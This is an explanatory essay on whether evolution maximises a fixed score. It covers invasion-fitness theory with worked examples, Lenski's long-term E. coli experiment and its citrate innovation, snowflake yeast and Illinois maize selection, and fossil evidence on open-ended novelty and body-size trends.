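*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives the conditions under which there is a quantity that selection always maximises, for a broad class of models. Fitness in these models is ρ(*X*, *E*), the long-run average growth rate of a type *X* in an environment *E*. The environment is everything outside an organism that affects it, including competitors of its own species.

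A new type's invasion fitness is its growth rate while it is still too rare to affect the environment. If this is negative, the type dies out. If it is positive, the type may spread, although a lone mutant can still die by accident. For every established type, however fast it breeds, ρ is exactly zero in the environment that it helps to create, because otherwise its numbers would grow without limit or dwindle to nothing. This resolves Price's puzzle about how fitness can keep increasing while staying near zero. A better type has a positive growth rate when it arrives, but that rate falls to zero as the type becomes common.

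Metz and colleagues define an optimisation principle as a formula ψ(*X*) that gives each type a single number, such that evolution maximises that number under every possible restriction on which types are available. If the formula didn't have to work under every restriction, anyone could wait to see which type evolution produced, give that type the highest number, and claim that evolution had maximised it.

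They prove that an optimisation principle exists if and only if a single number captures how an organism's traits affect whether its population can grow, and a higher number is better in every environment that the possible residents could create. They also prove that this is equivalent to the environment acting through one number, such as the amount of food left over. Evolution then drives this second number down as far as it will go. They call this a pessimisation principle, since each successful type leaves the world in a worse state for its competitors.

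The reasoning behind the equivalence is fairly simple. An optimisation principle has to work even if only two types are available, so it must predict the winner of every pairwise contest, which ranks all the types. One can then rank environments by the type that creates them, because fewer other types can grow in the environment left by a higher-ranked type. Conversely, if environments differ only in how harsh they are, one can rank types by how harsh an environment they can tolerate.

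*Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) states the same requirement as two conditions on which types can invade which. First, leaving ties aside, exactly one of any two types must be able to invade the other. Second, there must be no cycles, in which B can invade A, C can invade B, and A can invade C. The types can be ranked, and therefore given a score, if and only if both conditions hold.

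### Microbes competing for one resource

Suppose microbes live on a single resource, and *R* is the amount available. A type of microbe grows at the rate *bR* − 0.1, where *b* measures how well it turns the resource into offspring and 0.1 is its death rate. A type with *b* = 0.5 multiplies until it has reduced *R* to 0.2, where its growth rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.

Now a mutant with *b* = 0.8 appears. At *R* = 0.2 it grows at 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.06, so it spreads and uses more of the resource, until *R* falls to 0.125 and its growth rate returns to zero. The old type's growth rate is now 0.5 × 0.125 − 0.1 = −0.0375, so it dies out.

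Evolution here maximises *b* and minimises *R*, and if there were a highest possible *b*, evolution would have a target. But it doesn't maximise the growth rate of established types, which is zero both before and after a mutant takes over. Nor does it generally maximise how fast a type can multiply when food is plentiful. A mutant with *b* = 0.9 and a death rate of 0.3 would grow at 0.6 when *R* = 1, compared with 0.4 for the original type. But it would have to compete at *R* = 0.2, where its growth rate is −0.12, so it would lose to the original type, which can survive on less food.

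Even when there is a score, then, its formula depends on how organisms affect their surroundings. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with animals that have more offspring if they mature later but also run a greater risk of dying before they mature. The birth rate of adults is their age at maturity minus 1. If juveniles die at a rate of 0.25 and adults at a rate of 0.5, the formulas give two quite different answers:

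- If crowding reduces the number of births, selection favours maturing at age 5, because this maximises the expected number of offspring over a lifetime in an uncrowded world.
- If crowding kills juveniles instead, selection favours maturing at about age 3.2, because this maximises the highest juvenile death rate that the type can withstand.

The animals, the trade-off and the need to reproduce are the same in both cases, so somebody who knew only that evolution's objective was reproduction couldn't predict which age evolution would favour.

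### Three types that beat each other in a circle

In a hypothetical community of three kinds of bacteria, the first produces a poison that kills the second. The third is immune to the poison and outgrows the first because it doesn't spend energy making any. The second outgrows the third because immunity slows the third's growth. Each kind can therefore invade a population of one of the others but loses to the remaining one.

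No fixed score can describe this cycle, because the poisoner would have to score higher than the vulnerable type, the immune type higher than the poisoner, and the vulnerable type higher than the immune type.

The type with the higher growth rate always spreads, so the rule for success stays the same as the types replace one another. Only one type needs to be common at a time, so an observer who watched a single replacement could easily mistake it for progress up a scale. Birch notes that biologists have found contests of this kind in real populations, but neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's links can establish how common they are across nature.

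### A population that splits at a fitness minimum

A score can also fail to exist because two types can each invade the other. A standard model of competition shows how this happens. Let *x* be a trait such as beak size, and let *K*(*x*) be the carrying capacity, the number of birds of type *x* that the environment can support. It is highest at *x* = 0 and falls away on both sides along a bell curve with a width of 2. Birds with similar beaks eat similar seeds, so they compete more strongly. The strength of competition *a* is 1 between identical birds and falls with the difference between them, along a second bell curve:

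*K*(*x*) = *K*₀ exp(−*x*²/8)

*a*(*y* − *x*) = exp(−(*y* − *x*)²/(2*σ*²))

Here *K*₀ is the highest carrying capacity and *σ* is the width of competition. If *r* is the growth rate without competitors, a rare type *y* in a population of type *x* has this invasion fitness:

*s*(*y*, *x*) = *r* [1 − *a*(*y* − *x*) *K*(*x*)/*K*(*y*)]

If a population starts at *x* = 1 and the competition width is 1, a mutant at 0.5 has an invasion fitness of about +0.20*r*, while one at 1.5 has about −0.03*r*. Selection therefore moves the population towards 0, where the environment can support the most birds, which so far looks like hill climbing.

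When the population reaches 0, though, a mutant at 1 competes with it at only 61% of full strength. The environment supports fewer birds of the mutant's type, since *K*(0)/*K*(1) is about 1.13, but the reduced competition more than makes up for this. The mutant's invasion fitness is *r*(1 − 0.61 × 1.13), or about +0.31*r*. A mutant at −1 does equally well. Every other type can invade, so selection has led the population to a fitness minimum, where the residents' growth rate of zero is lower than that of any other type.

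The original type can also invade a population at 1, with an invasion fitness of about +0.46*r*, so neither eliminates the other. The population can then split into two lineages that evolve away from each other, which biologists call evolutionary branching. The model assumes that offspring copy their parents. In a sexual population, interbreeding would keep producing intermediate birds, so branching would also require birds to mate mostly with birds like themselves.

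If the competition width is 3 instead of 1, a mutant at 1 faces 95% of full competition from a population at 0. Its invasion fitness is *r*(1 − 0.95 × 1.13), or about −0.07*r*, so it cannot invade. Evolution then stops where the carrying capacity peaks. In this model, branching happens when competition is narrower than the range of food that supports the birds.

Even with broad competition, carrying capacity isn't a full optimisation principle. Types at 1 and −1 tie on carrying capacity, but each has an invasion fitness of about +0.20*r* against the other, so they would coexist if they were the only types available. Evolution can therefore have a definite stopping point even when no score ranks every type.

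### How often evolution has a fixed score

Metz and Geritz call models that meet both of their conditions "exceedingly rare" among realistic ones. Metz and colleagues suspect that optimisation principles appear so often in the literature because biologists have, knowingly or not, built models that produce them. These are judgements about models, and nobody has counted the proportion of natural populations with a fixed score. But the requirement is demanding, because when organisms need two different foods, or are threatened by both hunger and disease, there is usually no reason for these factors to reduce to one number.

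A fixed score can still be a good approximation for a while. Metz and Geritz point out that when all the competing types are very similar, gene frequencies change much as they would under small, constant differences in fitness. They also define a class of models with almost no frequency dependence, in which some of the simpler predictions roughly hold. So a biologist may be right to describe selection over a few generations as increasing a fixed score, but that doesn't show that the same score applied a million years earlier.

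"Reproduce or disappear" is therefore a fixed rule, but it usually doesn't give organisms a fixed score. This supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that there is no final organism better than their own argument did. But a critic who uses "objective" to mean the rule can still say that evolution has one. And because evolution usually lacks a fixed score, a designer whose program maximises one can't take reassurance from the fixed-criterion argument.

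The difference matters because a search with a constant ranking can run out of improvements, while one whose ranking depends on the population needn't. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed something similar to explain a pattern in the fossil record. Within many groups, lineages that had survived for a long time seemed as likely to die out as young ones, which is odd if species steadily become better at surviving. According to his Red Queen hypothesis, a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so it must keep adapting just to maintain its position. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who explains that one has to run to stay in the same place, and it was later borrowed for the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-improving AI system.

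But a population can keep evolving without producing anything new. In the circle of three bacteria, selection keeps replacing one type with another, but after three replacements the population is back to the type it started with. Hawks and doves don't even keep changing, since they settle at equal numbers. Branching adds types, but in the model they are all birds with larger or smaller beaks, because only beak size can vary.

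## Experiments that hold the criterion fixed in bacteria, yeast and maize

Living organisms can vary in far more ways than the birds in the branching model, so biologists can keep the conditions of selection the same for many generations and see whether anything new appears. The best-known attempt is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski started in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. By 2026 it had passed 80,000 generations, according to *Simulating the host niche*, an article on the experimental evolution of pathogens.

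### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Each population lives in 10 millilitres of liquid in a shaking incubator. Every 24 hours, a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of the culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The medium contains little glucose, which limits the bacteria's growth. They multiply about 100-fold, or roughly 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which revive when thawed.

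The researchers hold the food, temperature and dilution constant, but they don't choose which bacteria go into the next flask. The 1% they transfer is close to a random sample, so a type gets through by being numerous. It can become numerous by growing faster, by starting to grow sooner after the transfer, or in any other way that works.

To measure progress, they thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants in the same medium. One competitor forms red colonies on a test plate and the other white, because of a genetic marker that has no effect on growth in these conditions, so the researchers can count both types before and after. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

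*w* = ln(final number / initial number of evolved cells) / ln(final number / initial number of ancestral cells)

If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold in a day while the ancestors multiply 50-fold, *w* is 5.01/3.91, or about 1.28.

This measures success in competition, but people often misread it as a measure of how well the bacteria grow by themselves. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask. Each population still multiplies about 100-fold a day, as it did in 1988, because the dilution requires it. Price had hoped for a theorem about increase by a fixed standard. Nature doesn't supply such a standard, but in this experiment the frozen ancestors serve as one.

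### Whether fitness has a ceiling

Fitness rose in large steps during the first 2,000 generations or so and then much more slowly, as if it were approaching a maximum. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two simple curves with measurements from the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits, where *t* is the number of generations:

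Curve with a ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t* / (*t* + 4431)

Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Under the first formula, fitness can never exceed 1.7007. Under the second it has no upper limit, but each gain takes longer than the last. For fitness to rise by another 10%, the total number of generations has to increase about 2.7-fold. The formulas give these values:

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
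|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law and the curve with a ceiling are close together over the observed period, and both fit the data well, although the power law fits better. Its predictions are stronger evidence for it. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the later gains, while the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated them.

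Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on bacteria from 10,000 generations beyond the original data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine populations, using a 40,000-generation strain as the common opponent because small differences are easier to measure between well-matched competitors. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The gain was 2.4% in the first half of that period and 2.7% in the second, so there was no visible slowing.

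A recent reanalysis supports the overall trend but shows that a fitness score depends on the convention used to calculate it, even in a deliberately simple environment. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, calculated fitness from the 2013 data both per generation and per daily cycle. The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling both times. For the usual per-generation measure, it accounted for 70.1% of the variation, compared with 68.2% for the curve with a ceiling. But the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point, usually only slightly, and gave different populations as the fittest overall. One of more than 900 competitions dropped 261 places when Fink and Manhart switched from the per-cycle measure to the per-generation one. They also constructed a hypothetical case in which fitness levels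 off by one measure and keeps rising by the other.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski also built a model that explains why a power law might occur. In the model, bacteria with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of those mutations are lost, and a given mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already very fit. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) theorizes that if mutations mostly affect one functional module at a time, the modules should eventually improve at the same rate. The LTEE's genome sequences are consistent with this, but they test it only indirectly because nobody measured the modules themselves.

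Fitness could still have a maximum. A curve that approaches a higher ceiling more slowly might fit the data as well as the power law does. There are also only finitely many DNA sequences up to any given length, so some sequence among them must be the best at living in Lenski's flasks. But the maximum may be so far away that it makes no practical difference. Lenski and colleagues note that some bacteria in ideal conditions already grow as fast as the power law predicts for the flask populations after millions of generations.

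The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection in a constant environment can keep producing improvements for a very long time. It isn't good evidence that selection keeps producing new kinds of things, because bacteria that merely started growing slightly sooner each year could produce a similar curve. Higher fitness in the flask can even go with a narrower range of abilities. An article on the experiment's website, The LTEE, reports that the gains on glucose didn't reliably carry over to maltose, a sugar made of two joined glucose units, and that some lines can no longer grow on maltose at all.

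### Growth on citrate

One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which is hard to describe as more of the same. *E. coli* normally can't do this, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. The medium has always contained plenty of citrate, which the researchers add to bind metals, not as food. A bacterium that could feed on it appeared around generation 31,000. Its descendants dominated the population after generation 33,000, and the total number of bacteria rose several-fold.

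Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, worked out how this happened. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally switched off when oxygen is present. In the lineage that evolved to use citrate, a mutation duplicated a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA containing the gene. This put one copy behind a promoter (a sequence that switches on neighbouring genes) that is active when oxygen is present.

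The ability to grow on citrate was barely useful at first. When Blount and colleagues engineered the same genetic arrangement into a related strain, that strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, and then grew erratically. In the LTEE, the next transfer would have come long before growth began. The engineered strain still had a 1.0% competitive advantage over its parent. Later bacteria carried more copies of the arrangement, as many as nine in one case, and adding many copies to the related strain made it grow strongly on citrate.

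Evolution also combined existing parts elsewhere in the experiment. In *Promoter capture drives the emergence of proto-genes in Escherichia coli*, uz-Zaman, D'Alton and colleagues (2024) found that bacteria in the LTEE often begin to transcribe stretches of DNA that weren't genes, mostly after mutations place them next to existing promoters. These stretches could become new genes, although transcription doesn't mean that they do anything useful yet. Growth on citrate, by contrast, is clearly useful. In Taylor's terms it is probably expansive novelty, because a description of the population must now include a second food, but the concept of a food hasn't changed.

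To find out whether the innovation depended on the population's history, researchers restarted evolution from 270 bacterial clones taken from frozen samples of different generations. These experiments are called replays, after Stephen Jay Gould's question of what would happen if the tape of life were replayed. Thirteen of the clones produced citrate users, 17 times in all. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, and the ancestor never produced any, so some change in the intervening generations had made the trait more likely to evolve.

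Blount and colleagues conclude that at least two earlier mutations contributed. One probably arose before the population split into three main lineages, because clones from all three could produce citrate users. Another arose in the lineage where the trait evolved, since 8 of its 37 tested clones did so, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. The earlier mutations might have made the duplication more likely, or more useful once it occurred. To test this, they inserted many copies of the new arrangement into different bacteria. With these copies, the ancestor and members of the other two lineages grew poorly on citrate, so the genetic background affected how well the trait worked.

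*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one earlier mutation that improved growth on acetate and also helped the first weak citrate users avoid extinction. Lehman and Stanley would call this mutation a stepping stone because it was useful for a reason other than the discovery it led to. But it spread under a constant rule that favoured bacteria leaving more descendants, which counts against the claim that a fixed criterion must prevent such discoveries.

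The same rule didn't reliably produce them, either. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that only one of the 12 populations had evolved the trait after 30 years. They argue that a lineage had to keep the potential for it until competition subsided. A different population may have come close to a dead end. It had the lowest fitness of the nine that Lenski and colleagues tested and gained the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although less fit bacteria usually have more room to improve. It had unusually many mutations caused by a piece of DNA that inserts copies of itself into the genome. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that these disruptive mutations may have left the population fewer routes to improvement.

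The 2015 fitness measurements do not include the citrate users. The standard competition test assumes that both sides are competing for glucose, so its results are not meaningful when one side has another food. The best evidence for sustained fitness gains and the best example of novelty therefore come from different populations.

### Types that coexist in one flask

One LTEE population split into two types, L and S, which researchers named after their large and small colonies, even though the flask had only one limiting food. In the microbe example, by contrast, the best competitor leaves too little of the resource for anyone else. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that L and S lasted side by side for more than 14,000 generations. Both continued to evolve, and no third type replaced them.

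Similar splits occurred in other flasks. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from frozen samples of all 12 populations. According to the summary in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, separate lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some populations while new mutations took over within each. Competition between closely matched lineages is unlikely to last that long, so these lineages probably occupied different ecological niches. The Russian science site Elements (2017) reports such splits in at least nine populations. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* gives an average of about 16,000 generations for a new coexisting lineage to emerge.

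The experimenters did nothing to encourage cross-feeding, in which some cells feed on what others release. As bacteria consume glucose, they release by-products, and another type can specialise in eating those. The citrate users added another food, succinate, because the protein that imports citrate exports succinate in exchange. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* how the citrate users came to coexist with bacteria that couldn't use citrate.

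So the organisms did change the effective criterion, meaning what a variant must do to succeed in the conditions it meets. The researchers' procedure stayed the same, but a mutation that helps a cell eat succinate gives a larger advantage once other cells start releasing succinate. In the earlier notation, the score is *f*(*x*, *P*), and the bacteria change both *P* and the contents of the flask.

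It is less clear how much this affects the fitness curve. Lenski and colleagues argue that interactions among current competitors should favour mutations that help against those competitors, and that there is no reason to expect such interactions to produce steady gains against a distant ancestor. Those gains should reflect better adaptation to the constant parts of the environment. They also cite hundreds of earlier competitions among 21 samples from one population, which revealed no significant cycles in which each type beats the next and the last beats the first. A single ranking therefore seems to be a good approximation, at least for that population.

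A fixed score may still be only an approximation. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, published in 2025, re-examined five beneficial mutations from the early generations, singly and in pairs. Their effects depended on how common the mutants were, although biologists had considered them advantageous regardless of what other bacteria were present. Metz and Geritz's point about approximate scores applies here. A nearly fixed score can describe the average trend well and still miss the differences that let two types coexist.

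Some populations also changed how the search generates variants, so fixing the criterion does not necessarily fix the rest of the search. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 study had evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and they had the highest fitness at every point measured. The citrate users later evolved a high mutation rate too.

The bacteria may be rediscovering a few niches that a glucose flask makes possible rather than continually finding new ones. When researchers isolated one of two coexisting types and let it evolve alone, it repeatedly split into two types again. Communities separated by more than 30,000 generations did this in similar ways.

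### Yeast that sinks quickly

Lenski's bacteria can succeed by any means that leaves more descendants, but in the snowflake yeast experiments the researchers reward a particular trait. Baker's yeast usually lives as single cells, but a mutation that disables one gene makes daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, forming branched clusters that look like snowflakes. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that these clusters can evolve in as little as seven days. Each day, the researchers favour the clusters that sink fastest through liquid. Larger clusters sink faster, so this selects directly for size, as *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* explains.

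After 400 to 600 transfers, the clusters were 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. Simply adding cells wouldn't have been enough, because growing cells push against one another until the cluster breaks. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* lists three changes that got round the problem:

- The cells became less densely packed, which reduced the jamming.
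- The bonds between mother and daughter cells became larger and stronger.
- The branches became entangled, so that breaking a cluster meant breaking many bonds instead of one.

The researchers had selected for sinking, not for entangled branches. A fixed score for one trait can therefore produce new structures when the organism has to solve a physical problem to raise the score. Some organisms can raise it without solving such a problem. The same paper compares snowflake yeast with floc yeast, whose cells clump by sticking to one another. Floc yeast reached a visible size much more easily, probably because it only had to become stickier. Both had room to grow larger, but snowflake yeast, whose body plan was harder to scale up, evolved more new traits.

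The unit of selection also changed. When a snowflake cluster breaks, the pieces grow into new clusters, each descended from a single cell. The cells in a cluster are therefore usually genetically identical, and a mutation that strengthens the cluster appears throughout it. Selection can then favour some clusters over others, much as it does with organisms. This is arguably a more basic novelty than eating citrate, since describing it requires a new kind of reproducing individual. But the clusters' evolution didn't change the requirement that they sink.

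### Maize bred for oil and protein

The breeding of maize at the University of Illinois comes closest to an algorithm with a fixed objective function. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, C. G. Hopkins started in 1896 with a variety named Burr's White and bred one line from the ears with the most protein and another from those with the least. Breeders repeated the selection every year, and did the same for oil. *The Effects of Selection*, a 1915 report, gives an early result in which protein had risen from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high line and fallen to 7.71% in the low one.

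The lines continued to diverge for a century. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the figures after 100 generations:

| Trait | Starting population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The breeders brought in no seed from outside. The high lines could go far beyond the original range because many genes with small effects influence each trait. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, none accounting for more than 2%. If there were exactly 50 independent genes, each with equally common high-oil and low-oil versions, the chance that a randomly bred plant would have two copies of the high-oil version of every gene would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Such a plant would never turn up in an ordinary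 field, but selection can assemble the combination over many generations. New mutations may also have added genetic variation.

The low lines did reach a limit. Oil fell almost to zero, where breeders could no longer measure differences, and protein fell to about the minimum that a viable seed needs, according to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*. The high lines were still responding after 100 generations, so they still had useful variation. They can't respond forever, since no kernel can be more than 100% protein. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that when breeders reversed selection in the low lines after 48 generations, oil and protein quickly began to rise again.

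No one had grown maize kernels with 32% protein from Burr's White before, but most of the increase was in storage proteins that maize already makes. Taylor would call this exploratory novelty, because the same description of the kernel still applies, with a higher value for protein. The plants also couldn't change the selection criterion, because the breeders ranked ears by the same measurement each year and higher protein in other plants didn't lower a kernel's own protein content.

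If one of those maize plants had evolved an ability as surprising as growth on citrate, the breeders would have kept it only if its kernels also had the right amount of protein or oil. A mutant in Lenski's flasks that could eat something else had no such extra requirement to meet. This suggests that a fixed criterion restricts novelty less when organisms can satisfy it in many different ways. The comparison alone can't establish that, partly because the experiments ran for such different numbers of generations. A century of maize breeding is about 100 generations, which Lenski's bacteria complete in 15 days.

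## The record of life on Earth and whether its novelty is unbounded

Fossils cover about 3.5 billion years, compared with a century for the maize lines and less than four decades for Lenski's experiment, so they are the best evidence on whether evolution runs out of new things. Most people who cite evolution as a precedent assume that it doesn't. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reason, which is that the processes that produced today's organisms are, as far as anyone knows, still at work. But a process can continue after it has stopped producing anything new, as with the three bacteria that displace one another in a cycle.

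### What would count as unbounded novelty

In Taylor's scheme, a vertebrate species with an unusual number of vertebrae is an exploratory novelty, and a new species that can survive in a new way is an expansive one. Winged flight and vision are transformational because describing them requires new concepts. Taylor calls these potential examples because the label depends on the description one starts with.

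Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, whose scheme Taylor adapted, update the description whenever a new concept appears. Flight in bats would then count for less than flight in insects, which evolved it first. Taylor keeps the original description and counts both equally, arguing that each opened up further possibilities. Under Banzhaf's rule, evolution remains transformational only if it keeps producing new concepts, which is a much harder standard to meet.

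Transformational novelty often begins with a part that has useful properties besides the one that selection favoured. Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, argues that the bird's wing can't have begun as a means of flight, because 5% of a wing doesn't fly. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for useful features that selection didn't build for their present role. Nobody can list in advance all the uses a part might have, so it is equally hard to prove that evolution's novelty is bounded or that it is unbounded.

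Taylor also takes from Banzhaf a distinction between theoretical and effective open-endedness. A theoretically open-ended process would keep producing new things forever, while an effectively open-ended one produces enough of them in the time it has. A fixed set of parts may have so many useful combinations that evolution couldn't try them all within the lifetime of the universe. Fossils can be direct evidence only of effective open-endedness.

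### Counting fossil families

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tried to measure evolution's creativity by counting which new things last. For fossils, their unit is the taxonomic family, a group of related genera such as the cats. Each family gets a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time it survives. If *D* is the number of families alive at a given time and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are their ages, then:

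mean activity = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_D) / *D*

Three families aged 10, 50 and 240 million years have a total activity of 300 and a mean of 100. A separate statistic, new activity, adds up the counters of families that have only just lasted long enough to count as successful, and divides by *D*. Bedau and colleagues use these numbers to sort evolving systems into three classes:

- In class 1, nothing new proves useful.
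- In class 2, useful new things keep appearing, but the number present at any time stays within a limit.
- In class 3, useful new things keep appearing and the number present keeps growing.

Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to two catalogues covering roughly the last 570 million years. Michael Benton's lists 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's lists 3,358 families of marine animals. In both, the number of families grew over the long run despite several mass extinctions, so they put the biosphere in class 3, which they call unbounded. Echo, a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate, never got beyond class 2.

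The catalogues cannot show that life's novelty is unbounded. By definition, *D* is unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero as time goes to infinity, and no finite record can establish that. The definition is also oddly strict, because a quantity that grows forever at a rate that falls toward zero counts as bounded. For example, the power law for fitness in Lenski's flasks has no upper limit but would fail this test.

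Some of the growth in the catalogues may also be an artefact. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge the "pull of the present", the bias that arises because palaeontologists have more recent fossils to study than old ones. They also held the fossils to a looser standard than the software. For each run of Echo, they built a "neutral shadow" that copied the timing of births and deaths but chose at random which individuals reproduced and which died, and they credited Echo only with activity beyond the shadow's. For the fossils, they took a family's presence in the rocks as enough evidence that it was well adapted. Gould recalls realising, while working on random models of family trees in the early 1970s, how much apparent pattern chance alone could produce.

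*Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* exposed a deeper weakness in the test by presenting toy models that pass it. In one of them, every square of a grid is a ready-made niche, and hosts and parasites are strings of 32 ones and zeros. A match between their strings helps the parasite and hurts the host. Hosts slowly spread into empty squares, and Maley stops the program before the grid fills up. Diversity grows throughout the run and new strings keep proving useful, so the model falls in the same class as life on Earth. Maley concludes that nobody would be satisfied with such a system, since its niches come from the programmer and its products would never surprise anyone.

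The test doesn't measure how surprising an innovation is, because researchers choose the unit before they count. A hundred new beetle families raise *D* by a hundred, while the family containing the first animal with a nervous system raised it by one. Bedau and colleagues call this the emergence problem, and they expect large innovations to show up through the many families that follow. They may be right, but then the count is evidence of growing variety, and researchers still have to examine the organisms to identify the kind of novelty that produced it.

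### The major transitions

In their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined changes in what kind of thing reproduces. As Packard and colleagues describe it, entities that once reproduced separately begin to interact so closely that they become parts of a larger whole and can no longer reproduce alone. The wholes then form their own population, and the process can repeat. Single cells became animals and plants in this way, and some insects came to live in colonies where most individuals never breed. Snowflake yeast has gone through the first stages of such a change in the laboratory.

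These are the best examples of transformational novelty, but there are only a handful. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry considered them contingent, meaning they could easily not have happened, and thought there might be no more. Packard and colleagues mention a different view, in which each particular transition was an accident but transitions of some kind were bound to occur.

Part of the disagreement is about innovations that seem to have happened only once. If every organism with a trait inherited it from a single ancestor, the trait may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives several other explanations. Other lineages may have evolved the trait and died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to evolve it may have occupied the niche, or changed the environment, in a way that kept later lineages from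 evolving it. Conditions on Earth may have ruled the trait out until some threshold was crossed. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, also conclude that most of the key innovations can occur fairly readily once life exists.

If they are right, a planet that started over would probably produce complex life again. That wouldn't mean Earth has more transitions to come, because an innovation can be easy to reach and still be the last one. The transitions so far are so few and so far apart that nobody can tell whether the series has ended or is in a long gap.

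### Two jumps in body size

Body size leaves a much fuller record. Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, collected the sizes of the largest known fossils from each period. The largest organisms' volume grew by about 16 orders of magnitude, or 10 million billion times. About three quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, took place in two episodes that together make up a fifth of life's history:

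| When | Growth in maximum volume | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.9 billion years ago | About a millionfold | The eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus |
| 600 to 450 million years ago | About a millionfold | Eukaryotes with many cells |

The date of the first jump is based on *Grypania*, a fossil that some palaeontologists interpret as a tangle of microbes. If they are right, the jump may have happened as late as 1.6 billion years ago, but its size would be about the same.

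Neither kind of organisation was enough by itself. The oldest definite fossil of a multicellular eukaryote in the data, a red alga, is about 1.2 billion years old, so about 600 million years passed before the second jump began. Both jumps roughly coincide with rises in atmospheric oxygen, and Payne and colleagues suggest that the extra oxygen let organisms realise a potential they already had. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, a 2026 review, supports a cautious version of this, describing oxygen as a changing constraint on what could live where and rejecting the idea that it was a single trigger.

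Since the second jump, growth has been modest. The largest animals have become only about 30 times bigger in 450 million years, and the giant sequoia is about a thousand times bigger than the largest shelled cephalopod of that time. The record sizes of many animal phyla and plant divisions lie within a factor of 100 of each other, which Payne and colleagues take as a sign of upper bounds on size.

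We can't safely conclude that life has reached its maximum size. After the first jump, the maximum stayed about the same for roughly a billion years. An observer at the end of that period would have had better evidence of a permanent limit than anyone has today, but would have been wrong, because the limit applied to single cells and organisms made of many cells could grow past it.

### Passive and driven trends

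A rise in maximum size or complexity doesn't imply that anything pushes organisms in that direction. Gould argued that life had to begin near the simplest form that chemistry allows, so it could only spread towards greater complexity. He calls this lower limit the "left wall" in an article for Scientific American. Many lineages become simpler, but nobody notices because they move into territory that simple organisms already occupy. Bacteria have always been the most common kind of organism.

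A random walk illustrates the argument. Suppose each lineage moves up or down in complexity one step at a time, with equal probability, but can't go below its starting point. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 steps up. After 10,000 steps, it is about 80 steps up, and the most complex lineages are much higher. Yet no lineage had a tendency to rise, and the most common levels of complexity are still close to the starting point.

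Gould's argument is compatible with evolution being endlessly creative, although people often treat it as a denial of this. The random walk he describes has no upper limit, so the complexity of the most complex lineages keeps reaching new highs, at longer and longer intervals. But a steady push towards complexity could reach a limit fairly soon, so whether a trend has a cause that favours it is a separate question from whether it ends.

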